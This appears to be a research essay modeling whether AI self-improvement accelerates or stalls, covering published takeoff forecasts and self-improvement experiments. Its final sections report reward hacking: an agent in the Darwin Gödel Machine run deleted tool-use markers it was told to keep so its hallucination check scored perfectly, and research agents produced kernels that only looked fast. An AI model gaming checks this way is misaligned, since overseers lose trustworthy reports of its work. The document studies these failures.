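Ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but that each doubling eventually took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. This gives a *β* of about 0.2, compared with about 3 for the American economy as a whole.

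Now suppose that AI systems do the research. The amount of research labor is then *C* × *A*, where *C* is the available computing power and *A* is the AI's efficiency, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

rate of change of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If computing power stays fixed, *δ* × *C*^*λ* is a constant, *k*. Writing *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β* leaves the standard equation:

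rate of change of *A* = *kA*^*r*

The returns parameter *r* combines the benefit of having more AI researchers with the growing difficulty of their work. With no duplication (*λ* = 1), the *β* for computer chips gives an *r* of 1.8 and the *β* for the whole economy gives an *r* of −1.

Duplication could lower *r* considerably. Bisht and colleagues' figure for hypotheses from one model would suggest that every tenfold increase in copies multiplies useful research by only 2.9. In that case *λ* would be 0.46, and *r* would be about 1.3 using the *β* for chips. This estimate is very rough, because coming up with hypotheses is only part of research.

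*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines *r* differently, as a ratio with *β* in the denominator. Under both definitions, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

### Slowing without stopping

In the standard equation, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go like this:

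| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten, a roughly thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 years | 262,000 years | 350,000 years |
| 0 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years |

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With an *r* of 2, *A* would become infinite after two years. Ord calls this a singularity and doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. The equation would stop matching reality before *A* became infinite.

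When *r* is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms but never stops, because *kA*^*r* is positive whenever *A* is. An *r* of −1 is still a stall for practical purposes, since 350,000 years is too long to wait. But the slowdown begins immediately and follows the same pattern at every level of capability. The equation cannot describe an AI that improves rapidly up to some level and then stops, or one that stops for ten years and then starts improving again.

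This follows from using a power of *A*, which economists do partly for convenience. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, say that the choice makes the mathematics manageable but might not be realistic. They note that ideas could instead become easier to find after some point, or could run out, which would reduce the growth rate to zero. Research could also go through good and bad periods as major new technologies appear.

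### The supply of designs

A different model shows what the power of *A* assumes about undiscovered designs. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats each new design as a random draw. Designs vary in quality, and people use only the best one so far. After *K* designs, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in *K*. The size of the improvement depends on how rare very good designs are.

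Suppose the chance that a design is better than *x* is *x*^(−*β*), a pattern called a Pareto distribution. The best of *K* designs then has a quality of about *K*^(1/*β*). If each researcher tests designs at a steady rate, a little calculus turns this into Jones's equation with a *λ* of 1. Other patterns give different equations:

| Chance that a design is better than *x* | Best quality after *K* designs | Improvement rate is proportional to |
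|---|---|---|
| *x*^(−*β*) (Pareto) | About *K*^(1/*β*) | *L* × *A*^(1 − *β*) |
| *e*^(−*x*) (exponential) | About ln(*K*) | *L* × *e*^(−*A*) |
| 1 − *x*, up to a maximum of 1 (uniform) | About 1 − 1/*K* | *L* × (1 − *A*)^2 |

In the second row, doubling the best quality requires squaring the number of designs, for example from a thousand to a million. Jones shows that steady growth is still possible if researchers can evaluate enough combinations of existing ideas, because *N* ingredients can be combined into 2^*N* recipes. In the third row, improvement stops at the best possible design.

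Using Jones's equation for AI therefore assumes that there is always a much better design to find, and that such designs become rare only gradually. The random-draw model makes two further assumptions that rule out the traps in this debate. Each draw is independent of the last, so a search cannot get stuck on a local optimum. Researchers also learn the true quality of each design they test, so they never prefer a design that has stored the answers to one that can actually program.

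### One level where progress stops

Ord generalizes the equation by replacing *kA*^*r* with any function *f*(*A*). The time to get from one level to another is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) between them, which adds up the times for all the small gains along the way. Growth can continue without limit only if *f*(*A*) is above zero at every level, a requirement Ord calls the "positivity condition".

A trap breaks this condition. Suppose an AI improves faster and faster until it reaches level 50, where no change it can make would increase its capability. Then *f*(50) is zero and the AI stays at 50, even if it would have improved a thousand times faster at level 51. Ord notes that small changes to *f* usually don't alter the overall kind of growth unless they bring *f* to zero or below at some level.

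A short stretch where *f* is close to zero but not zero causes a plateau, which can last longer than all the rest of the growth. If an AI's capability doubles every year, it takes about 50 days to get from level 10 to level 11. If progress between those two levels is 100 times slower, the same step takes almost 14 years, after which capability doubles every year again.

When *f* depends only on *A*, a complete halt is permanent, because nothing in the equation changes once *A* stops. In reality, people could write a better test or buy more chips while the AI was stuck. Ord mentions that if growth can also depend on time, capability may dip for a while and still explode later. A takeoff model that includes only the AI may therefore show a temporary plateau as permanent.

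### Why faster rounds are not enough

In the equations so far, each gain also immediately speeds up research. Ord instead uses separate rounds, each lasting one generation time. He proves that a singularity then requires the rounds to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, and the gains to add up without limit.

Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on meet the first requirement, since they add up to four years. The second can be met even if the gains shrink from round to round, as long as they don't shrink too quickly. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, although the total after a million rounds is only about 14. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2.

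Doing well on one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. An AI that completes a million rounds a second gains nothing if every round adds zero. Faster rounds could help a trapped AI by giving it more attempts to find a way out, as in the search examples, but Ord's model doesn't include such attempts because the gain in each round is an input.

Ord also considers it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. The shortest rounds change only the software around a model, and he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. If rounds reach a minimum length and each one still raises capability by the same percentage, capability then grows exponentially.

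### Ceilings and the last phase

Ord adds a ceiling to the equation by subtracting a second term that starts very small and grows until it cancels the first. The standard example is logistic growth, in which the rate of change is *kA* − *kA*^2/*M*. When *A* is 1% of the ceiling *M*, the second term removes 1% of the growth. It removes half the growth when *A* is halfway to the ceiling and all the growth when *A* reaches the ceiling.

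This kind of ceiling could arise as designs approach the best possible one. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could still lose a game stacked against it. But the second term could also come from the difficulty of managing a larger and more complicated system, which might stop progress well before that point. Good similarly worried about a brain too large to organize. Ord gives no separate equation for an explosion that stops early because of limits in the AI that began it.

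He combines the minimum round length with a ceiling on capability to describe an intelligence explosion in phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off. On this account, capability could still rise a great deal during the second exponential phase, so the end of acceleration would not mean that a stall was near.

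A halt could also come with less warning. In the 2022 review, Jones considers an economy in which machines do all the research and there is a best possible idea. Growth accelerates until the machines reach that idea, which takes a finite time, and then no ideas are left. Progress in ideas could therefore be fastest shortly before it ended.

### What early growth cannot show

Ord warns that measuring growth over a limited period can't show whether it will explode, because that depends on *f* at every level, including levels that no AI has reached. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard equation, this acceleration would point to a singularity. But if the same pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*^2), which is extremely fast but never infinite.

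An AI could show an *r* of 2 from level 1 to level 49 and still stall at level 50. Ord thinks a measured *r* above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is limited evidence against it. If the true value is close to 1, ordinary measurement errors can reverse the forecast.

In the version based on Jones's equation, *A* measures efficiency, so Ord says the model describes an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. An AI could become a thousand times cheaper to run and still be unable to do anything new. Ord regards the model as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence.

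Some measures can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability on the tasks in question. The coding system with 100 stored answers would reach that reliability, so a graph of this measure would shoot upward as if there were an intelligence explosion, even though the system's programming ability did not improve.

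### When some improvements are shortcuts

The standard equation does not separate real improvements from those that only raise a score. Two recent papers come closer to doing so. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows that only part of an AI's potential contribution to research may survive the whole development process. It treats this loss separately from the growing difficulty of research and from the delay before an improvement becomes useful.

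*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a process in which a checker accepts or rejects proposed programs. If the programs can run without limit and adapt to the checker, no checker that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. Hiding the checker from the system that writes the proposals does not solve the problem. A checker can give guarantees if the tests and the number of proposals are limited, but only about the score on those tests. That score can rise in every round while the true score falls. The proof shows that some mistakes are unavoidable in the general case, but not how common they would be in practice.

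An invented extension of the standard equation shows why the number of mistakes matters less than how that number changes. Let *s* be the share of accepted improvements that are degenerate. Real ability then grows at a rate of *k*(1 − *s*)*A*^*r*, while the score grows at the full rate, *kA*^*r*, because every accepted improvement raises it.

If *s* is always 50%, real ability grows half as fast at every level, so reaching any given level takes twice as long. An AI with an *r* of 2 that would have reached a singularity in two years reaches it in four. If *s* is always 90%, it takes 20 years. But *r* stays the same, so no constant *s* below 100% can turn accelerating growth into a stall.

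This differs from Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor, where wasting a tenth of the improvements could end the reaction. A neutron causes at most one fission, but an AI in the growth equation keeps its abilities and can continue using them to look for improvements. The equation seems closer to how AI companies work, since they can keep using a model until it finds an improvement, if any remain.

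The result is very different if *s* rises with capability. Suppose that *r* is 1, the AI starts at an ability of 1, and ability would double every year without shortcuts. Let *s* equal *A*/100, so that 1% of accepted improvements are degenerate at the start and half are when ability reaches 50. Real ability then follows the logistic curve:

| Years | Ability without shortcuts | Real ability | Score | Degenerate share of new improvements |
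|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 24% |
| 6.6 | 99 | 50 | 69 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 243 | 91% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 580 | 99.7% |

The shortcuts make hardly any difference for the first three years. The AI reaches an ability of 50 after about 6.6 years instead of 5.6, and it never passes 100. By year 15 real improvement has almost stopped, but the score is still rising by about 69 points a year. With a higher *r*, the AI would approach 100 sooner but still not pass it.

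The share of degenerate improvements, *s*, doesn't have to reach 100% to stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the useful share, 1 − *s*, is *A*^(−0.3), so about half of improvements are degenerate at an ability of 10 and three-quarters at 100. This lowers *r* by 0.3. An AI with an *r* of 1.2, whose progress would have accelerated, now has an *r* of 0.9, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

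Developers might repair their tests. If they replaced them in year 15 and *s* dropped to *A*/10,000, ability would start doubling about once a year again. The apparent ceiling at 100 would turn out to be a plateau, and growth would not slow again until ability approached 10,000.

Finally, suppose that a more capable AI wastes less of its effort on shortcuts, perhaps because it helps to write better tests. Let *s* be 1/(1 + *A*), with *r* still at 1. Half of accepted improvements are degenerate at the start, but only about 1% are by the time ability reaches 100. This AI reaches an ability of 50 after 7.1 years, and shortcuts never delay it by more than about 17 months, whatever level of ability it reaches.

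Whether an AI keeps improving depends on how the share of wasted improvements changes as AI becomes more capable. An AI that starts with half its improvements wasted can improve without limit if that share falls, while one that starts with 1% wasted can get stuck if it rises. We can't tell which will happen from a single measurement of how often today's models cheat.

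## What published takeoff forecasts assume about plateaus

The best-known takeoff forecasts put numbers into equations like these. Progress in them can slow and sometimes reaches a ceiling, but they usually don't account for a search that gets stuck, or for changes that raise a score without improving anything else.

### A distant ceiling

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a scenario that begins when AI takes over AI research completely. A company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, and its computing power stays the same from then on. Davidson and Houlden draw values at random from the ranges below, calculate how software would improve, and repeat this many times.

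| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed-up in software progress when AI takes over | 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8 |
| Returns parameter *r* | 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 |
| Room for software to improve before the ceiling | A million times to ten quadrillion times |

Progress stops at the ceiling because each doubling of software efficiency lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero. If *r* starts at 1.2 and software can become ten billion times as efficient, which is about 33 doublings, *r* drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress therefore speeds up until software is roughly 45 times as efficient, then slows down. If the parameter for duplicated work and scarce computing power is 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), then halfway through the 33 doublings, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. With a tenth of the doublings left, each takes more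 than four times as long as the last.

Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, and about the same chance that at least three years of AI progress fit into one year. But they always set the ceiling at least a million times above the starting point, which is about six years of progress at the recent pace, so their results cannot include an early halt. They acknowledge that they did not model the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over, or that superhuman AI finds a radically better approach, and they expect their results to understate the extremes in both directions.

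The forecasts' values for *r* assume that measured progress is real. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the necessary research effort has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. The ratio of the two growth rates is the starting point for *r*. If real efficiency had grown a sixth more slowly than measured efficiency, an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 1.0 and progress would no longer accelerate. This would require the ratio of measured to real efficiency to keep rising. If measured efficiency were always double the real value, both would grow by the same percentage each year and *r* would not change.

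Eth and Davidson examine two obstacles to an intelligence explosion: a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, and the months it can take to train each new system. They expect both to slow progress, but neither involves choosing the wrong improvements.

### Explosions that fizzle

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes closer to describing a plateau. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

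The model has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The group calls such an AI a "superhuman AI researcher", and human researchers are then obsolete. In the last stage, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. These limits usually make little difference before superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, at virtually all mental tasks, is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional.

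In some simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls before AI reaches superintelligence, which then arrives only after computing power has grown further. The outcome depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With median settings and better taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. The first ten doublings together would then take about 26 times as long as the first alone. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

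In this model, a fizzle followed by a recovery is a plateau caused by too little progress per experiment. More chips can end it. The model has no faulty tests, so a better test would have no effect.

With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years. The other 57% includes slow, steady progress as well as fizzles, so it isn't the probability of a stall. Lifland's own estimate is higher, at 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chipmaking and the wider economy.

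The AI Futures Project's model assumes that measured progress is real. For coding, it extends a trend in "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete reliably. The nonprofit METR measures task length by how long people need to do the same task. To estimate how fast research taste improves, the group looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures. The group warns that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability, but its simulations don't include an AI whose scores rise while its ability doesn't improve.

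### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecast dates forward sharply after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. They calculated that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

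They therefore kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They checked this result with simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend. Extending the trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Using the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Extending a trend assumes that it continues, so these methods can't predict a stall. They also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence takes about a year if improving software alone is enough for a singularity, a condition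 that rules out a stall.

Discarding the simulations that were too slow is reasonable, but it removes only those that had already fallen behind by November 2026. It provides no information about obstacles AI has not yet reached.

The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar objection about one step. In the AI Futures Model, going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything is just another milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress usually dispute this, because they think the step requires data from outside AI research. Faster research at Anthropic is therefore no evidence against a ceiling at that step. The AI Futures Project itself calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".

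### Forecasts built on economic growth

According to the AI Futures Project, the GATE model from the research organization Epoch AI estimates how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. As training approaches that amount, AI takes over more research tasks, which makes software more efficient and brings human-level AI closer. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034.

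GATE's software equation is in the same family as Jones's, so it has no term for a halt. GATE also links the share of tasks that AI can do to "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Shortcuts could enter only as an error in that link, for instance if software appeared more efficient but could do no more tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's creators don't claim it describes the period after full automation well. A trap in self-improvement would matter most in that period.

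Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. If it isn't, acceleration fades, but progress can continue. Their list of future work includes measuring the returns to research "off the balanced growth path", on which effort and results both grow at steady rates. An intelligence explosion would suddenly depart from that path, so returns measured during steady growth may not apply to it. They also leave research taste, and separate kinds of research such as software and hardware, for later work.

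*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) addresses the second of these by modeling innovation as a network of fields with feedback between them. In this model, a trap in software research would not necessarily stop progress in chips, and better chips could help software research recover.

### Limits on dividing up research

Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most growth equations assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. With enough researchers, technology could then advance at any speed, which Trammell finds implausible. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory today, they won't double its productivity in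 ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds.

He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up, coordinating and combining their work. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000. The other 990,000 add nothing until its tools improve. What happens next depends on how fast that is:

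| Improvement in tools for coordinating research | Result after AI takes over research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The same explosion as in the standard equations |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Perhaps a higher growth rate, but no lasting acceleration |

Technology keeps growing exponentially even in the last case, so it does not stall. Trammell gives no probabilities and says hardly anyone has studied how fast such tools improve. He still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion.

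He considers past measurements of algorithm quality informative but not sufficient. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there will be no explosion without additional resources. If they have improved faster, whether one occurs still depends on the tools. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way.

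The same limit could make a trap last longer, because a company that can't coordinate its AI researchers may pay for a million attempts and get only a few thousand different ones.

### Why new data may not settle the matter

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on whether progress is more likely to speed up or level off. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to superintelligence, while the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of humans in at least some important areas.

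Participants often misunderstood one another because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined that each round of automation would speed up the next. Others imagined that AI would take over more and more of the work, but with results too small to keep capability rising, so the explosion would stall.

Two other scenarios leave people with a lasting role. In one, based on a rule from computing called Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't do limit the speed of research. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, however quick the AI is. In the other, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research could become very fast without becoming fully automatic.

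Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each group can explain away unwelcome results. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a limit to its intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software that connects it to the computer. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that these tasks were the easiest to describe and judge, and that rapid progress on them would only bring the next obstacle sooner.

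The reaction to METR's estimate partly supports this warning. The estimate changed the minds of everyone who wrote the November update, so evidence can move forecasts a long way. But Tadepalli concluded that the same estimate had no bearing on the step he doubted. Disagreement about a stall caused by shortcuts would be even harder to settle with data, because test scores could keep rising during the stall.

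### Why modelers leave traps out

Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out traps partly for practical reasons. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They estimate how much research it takes to double the efficiency of AI software, but don't model how an AI would find the improvements. Adding a term for traps would require estimates of how common they are and how long they last, and nobody has good data on either.

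Daniel Kokotajlo, another modeler at the AI Futures Project, points to the field's record over the past ten years, which he describes as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He finds it plausible that AI is still poor at learning on the job and still needs much more data than people do. But he thinks AI research could speed up dramatically without solving either problem, and that the faster research would soon solve both.

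This record is good evidence that the field does not stay stuck for long when people direct the research. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that choose their own improvements, because it was people who noticed that a method had stopped working and tried something else.

Lifland accounts for factors missing from the model by adjusting its results himself. He moved his median for when advanced AI arrives from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of data shortages and possible mistakes in the model. He also thinks unknown limitations would slow the takeoff after that, but that stronger considerations favor a faster one. Adjustments like these can shift or widen a forecast, but they don't show what would happen if progress stopped for ten years and then resumed.

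### Two peaks in the forecast

Adding traps to a forecast could change its shape. Suppose a takeoff without traps lasts between one and three years, with every length in that range equally likely. Now add a 30% chance of a trap that lasts between 5 and 15 years:

| Length of takeoff | No traps | 30% chance of a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| Average | 2 years | 5 years |
| 90th percentile | 2.8 years | 13.7 years |

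The new forecast has two peaks, with no chance of a takeoff that lasts between three and six years. The median moves by only about five months, so publishing the median alone would hide the trap almost completely. The gap between the peaks depends on the invented trap lengths. If short traps were common too, the forecast might have one peak and a long tail.

Modelers besides Davidson and Houlden already discuss wider forecasts. Lifland moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, and Kokotajlo widened his forecast in both directions. The AI Futures Project says its older model was more "binary", with more weight on very fast and very slow takeoffs. Its newer model puts less weight on both extremes because it includes growth in computing power, which keeps progress going in slow takeoffs. The example above suggests that traps could bring back the two peaks, but none of these groups has forecast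 this.

### Less trust in test scores

Modelers have been more open about depending on test scores. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for relying so heavily on time horizons. One setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing it can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

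Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he was "quite nervous" about relying on the time-horizon trend. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". For example, it isn't clear what time horizon an AI would need to replace every programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures: how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

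An AI can't raise either of the new measures for long just by memorizing benchmark answers, because engineers and customers would notice that the AI didn't work. However, the November update acknowledges that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, not only on the AI's ability.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. Such comparisons can correct a forecast that is too fast or too slow, but they mostly compare predicted measurements with actual ones. If a measurement stopped tracking ability, a forecast could match the measurements and still be wrong about ability.

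These modelers mainly discuss whether today's tests measure ability well and whether the trends will continue. Traps raise a further concern, though this is an inference. A test that tracked ability well while people chose the improvements may stop tracking it once AI systems make thousands of changes selected by that test.

### A steeper rise after a plateau

A long plateau could make the rise that follows it faster. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, early takeoffs tend to be fast, but Kokotajlo doubts this connection. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be "extremely fast", because companies would have vast amounts of computing power by then. He also expects the first methods that work to waste computing power, which would leave AI many easy ways to make them more efficient.

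He was discussing a takeoff that starts late, but his reasoning also applies to one that starts and then stalls. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, with half of this progress coming from more computing power, which means computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If it kept growing at that rate through a five-year plateau, companies would have about 300 times as much at the end. In the growth equation based on Jones's, with a *λ* of 0.5, research would then go about 18 times as fast as before the plateau. A doubling of efficiency that would have taken a year would take about three weeks.

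Investors might not keep paying for chips through five years without progress. If computing power grew by only 30% a year, companies would have less than four times as much by the end as at the start, and research would be only about twice as fast. Investors would be more likely to keep spending if test scores were still rising, since they might not know that progress had stopped. A hidden stall could therefore lead to a steeper recovery than an obvious one, unless customers noticed the problem first and stopped paying.

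Unused ideas could also pile up, though this inference goes beyond Kokotajlo's argument. If the developers in the coding example had saved the slightly better versions they rejected, they could retest them once they fixed the test, and might quickly make several years' worth of improvements. But some of the ideas would no longer fit the current system, and others would duplicate one another.

Trammell's limit could also slow the recovery. A company with 300 times as much computing power could run 300 times as many AI researchers, but it might first have to work out how to divide the research among them.

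## What experiments with self-improving systems have found

Since 2025, researchers have built AI systems that repeatedly rewrite parts of their own software. Most of these systems don't change the underlying language model, only its tooling, which is the code that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. They are tiny compared with an intelligence explosion, but they show how self-improving systems cheat on tests and whether cheating stops them from improving.

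### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, an agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program scored the new version on programming tasks and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

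The archive was meant to keep the search from getting stuck. The program favored high-scoring agents with few descendants, but it could return to any agent it had stored. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents, which a search that kept only improvements would have discarded. Without the archive, a bad change made later progress harder. When Zhang and colleagues kept the archive but had the original agent write every change, the gains tapered off quickly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

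Most of the improvement on SWE-bench carried over to a second programming benchmark, Polyglot, where the best agent solved 28.9% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 14.2%. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. An agent improved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a form of dishonesty in which Claude, when given very long input, sometimes reported made-up results from tools it had not run. The agents earned points for stopping this, and the check relied on markers that the software recorded whenever an agent used a tool. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The check could no longer detect made-up results, but the agent had not fixed the problem. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67.

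This is a real case of the problem in the invented coding example, where the best honest design scores lower than the cheat. Nothing in the scores favored the honest agent, and the cheating agent's score could not go any higher. People discovered the cheating by looking at the change to the agent's code. The agents could not see the checking code in this case, and Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when they could.

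### A research agent with better tooling

The most detailed experiment so far comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. If the new version does better research on the same budget, it replaces the old one and becomes the next version to be rewritten.

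The outer loop judged each version on three kinds of work: training machine-learning models, designing algorithms for contest puzzles and improving the tooling of other AI agents. While a research agent worked, it saw only a public score. The outer loop used a private score, based on data the research agent never saw, to decide what to keep.

In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last at step 85. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

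Some of the changes address the local optima described earlier. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so on one puzzle almost everything it tried descended from a single draft. The final agent switches among five strategies, and every five steps it also develops its best solution so far with a different strategy. Another change replaced the full history of a project with a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

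Srikanth and colleagues then tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
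| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains were real and extended to weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. But on three of the four benchmarks, they had leveled off by step 47. After that, the loop's selection score kept rising, but only the result on contest puzzles clearly improved.

### Less reward hacking

Selecting agents by score might produce agents that are better at cheating. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues gave the agents a kind of task that had not been used to select them: speeding up kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels to train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel was faster by itself but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up.

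The starting agent did this in 55% of cases, the agent from step 47 in 39% and the agent from step 85 in 32%. The human-designed agent did so in 39%. The selection score did not directly reward the decrease.

With only 38 cases, the final agent's lead over the human-designed one amounts to about three cases. The fall from 55% to 32% is more convincing, at about nine cases. The definition depends only on results, so it would also include a kernel that an agent had tuned too closely to the speed test without meaning to cheat.

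Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a reminder, added to the agent's prompts, that a hidden test will score its work and that it should prefer solutions that generalize. Another safeguard, a rule against choosing solutions with a lucky high score, never changed a choice. The final agent also included a repair for a fault that the loop could have exploited, in which a scoring script abandoned every test case whenever one failed.

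In the growth equations, improvement continues or stalls depending on whether the share of wasted improvements falls or rises as AI becomes more capable. In this experiment, reward hacking fell as the agents got better. But every version of the research agent used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the result shows that better tooling can reduce reward hacking, but not how a more capable model would behave.

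The private score probably mattered a great deal. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher public score than the current agent. A loop that used the public score to choose rewrites could have kept them, and the next round would then have built on them, even though some had probably just been lucky.
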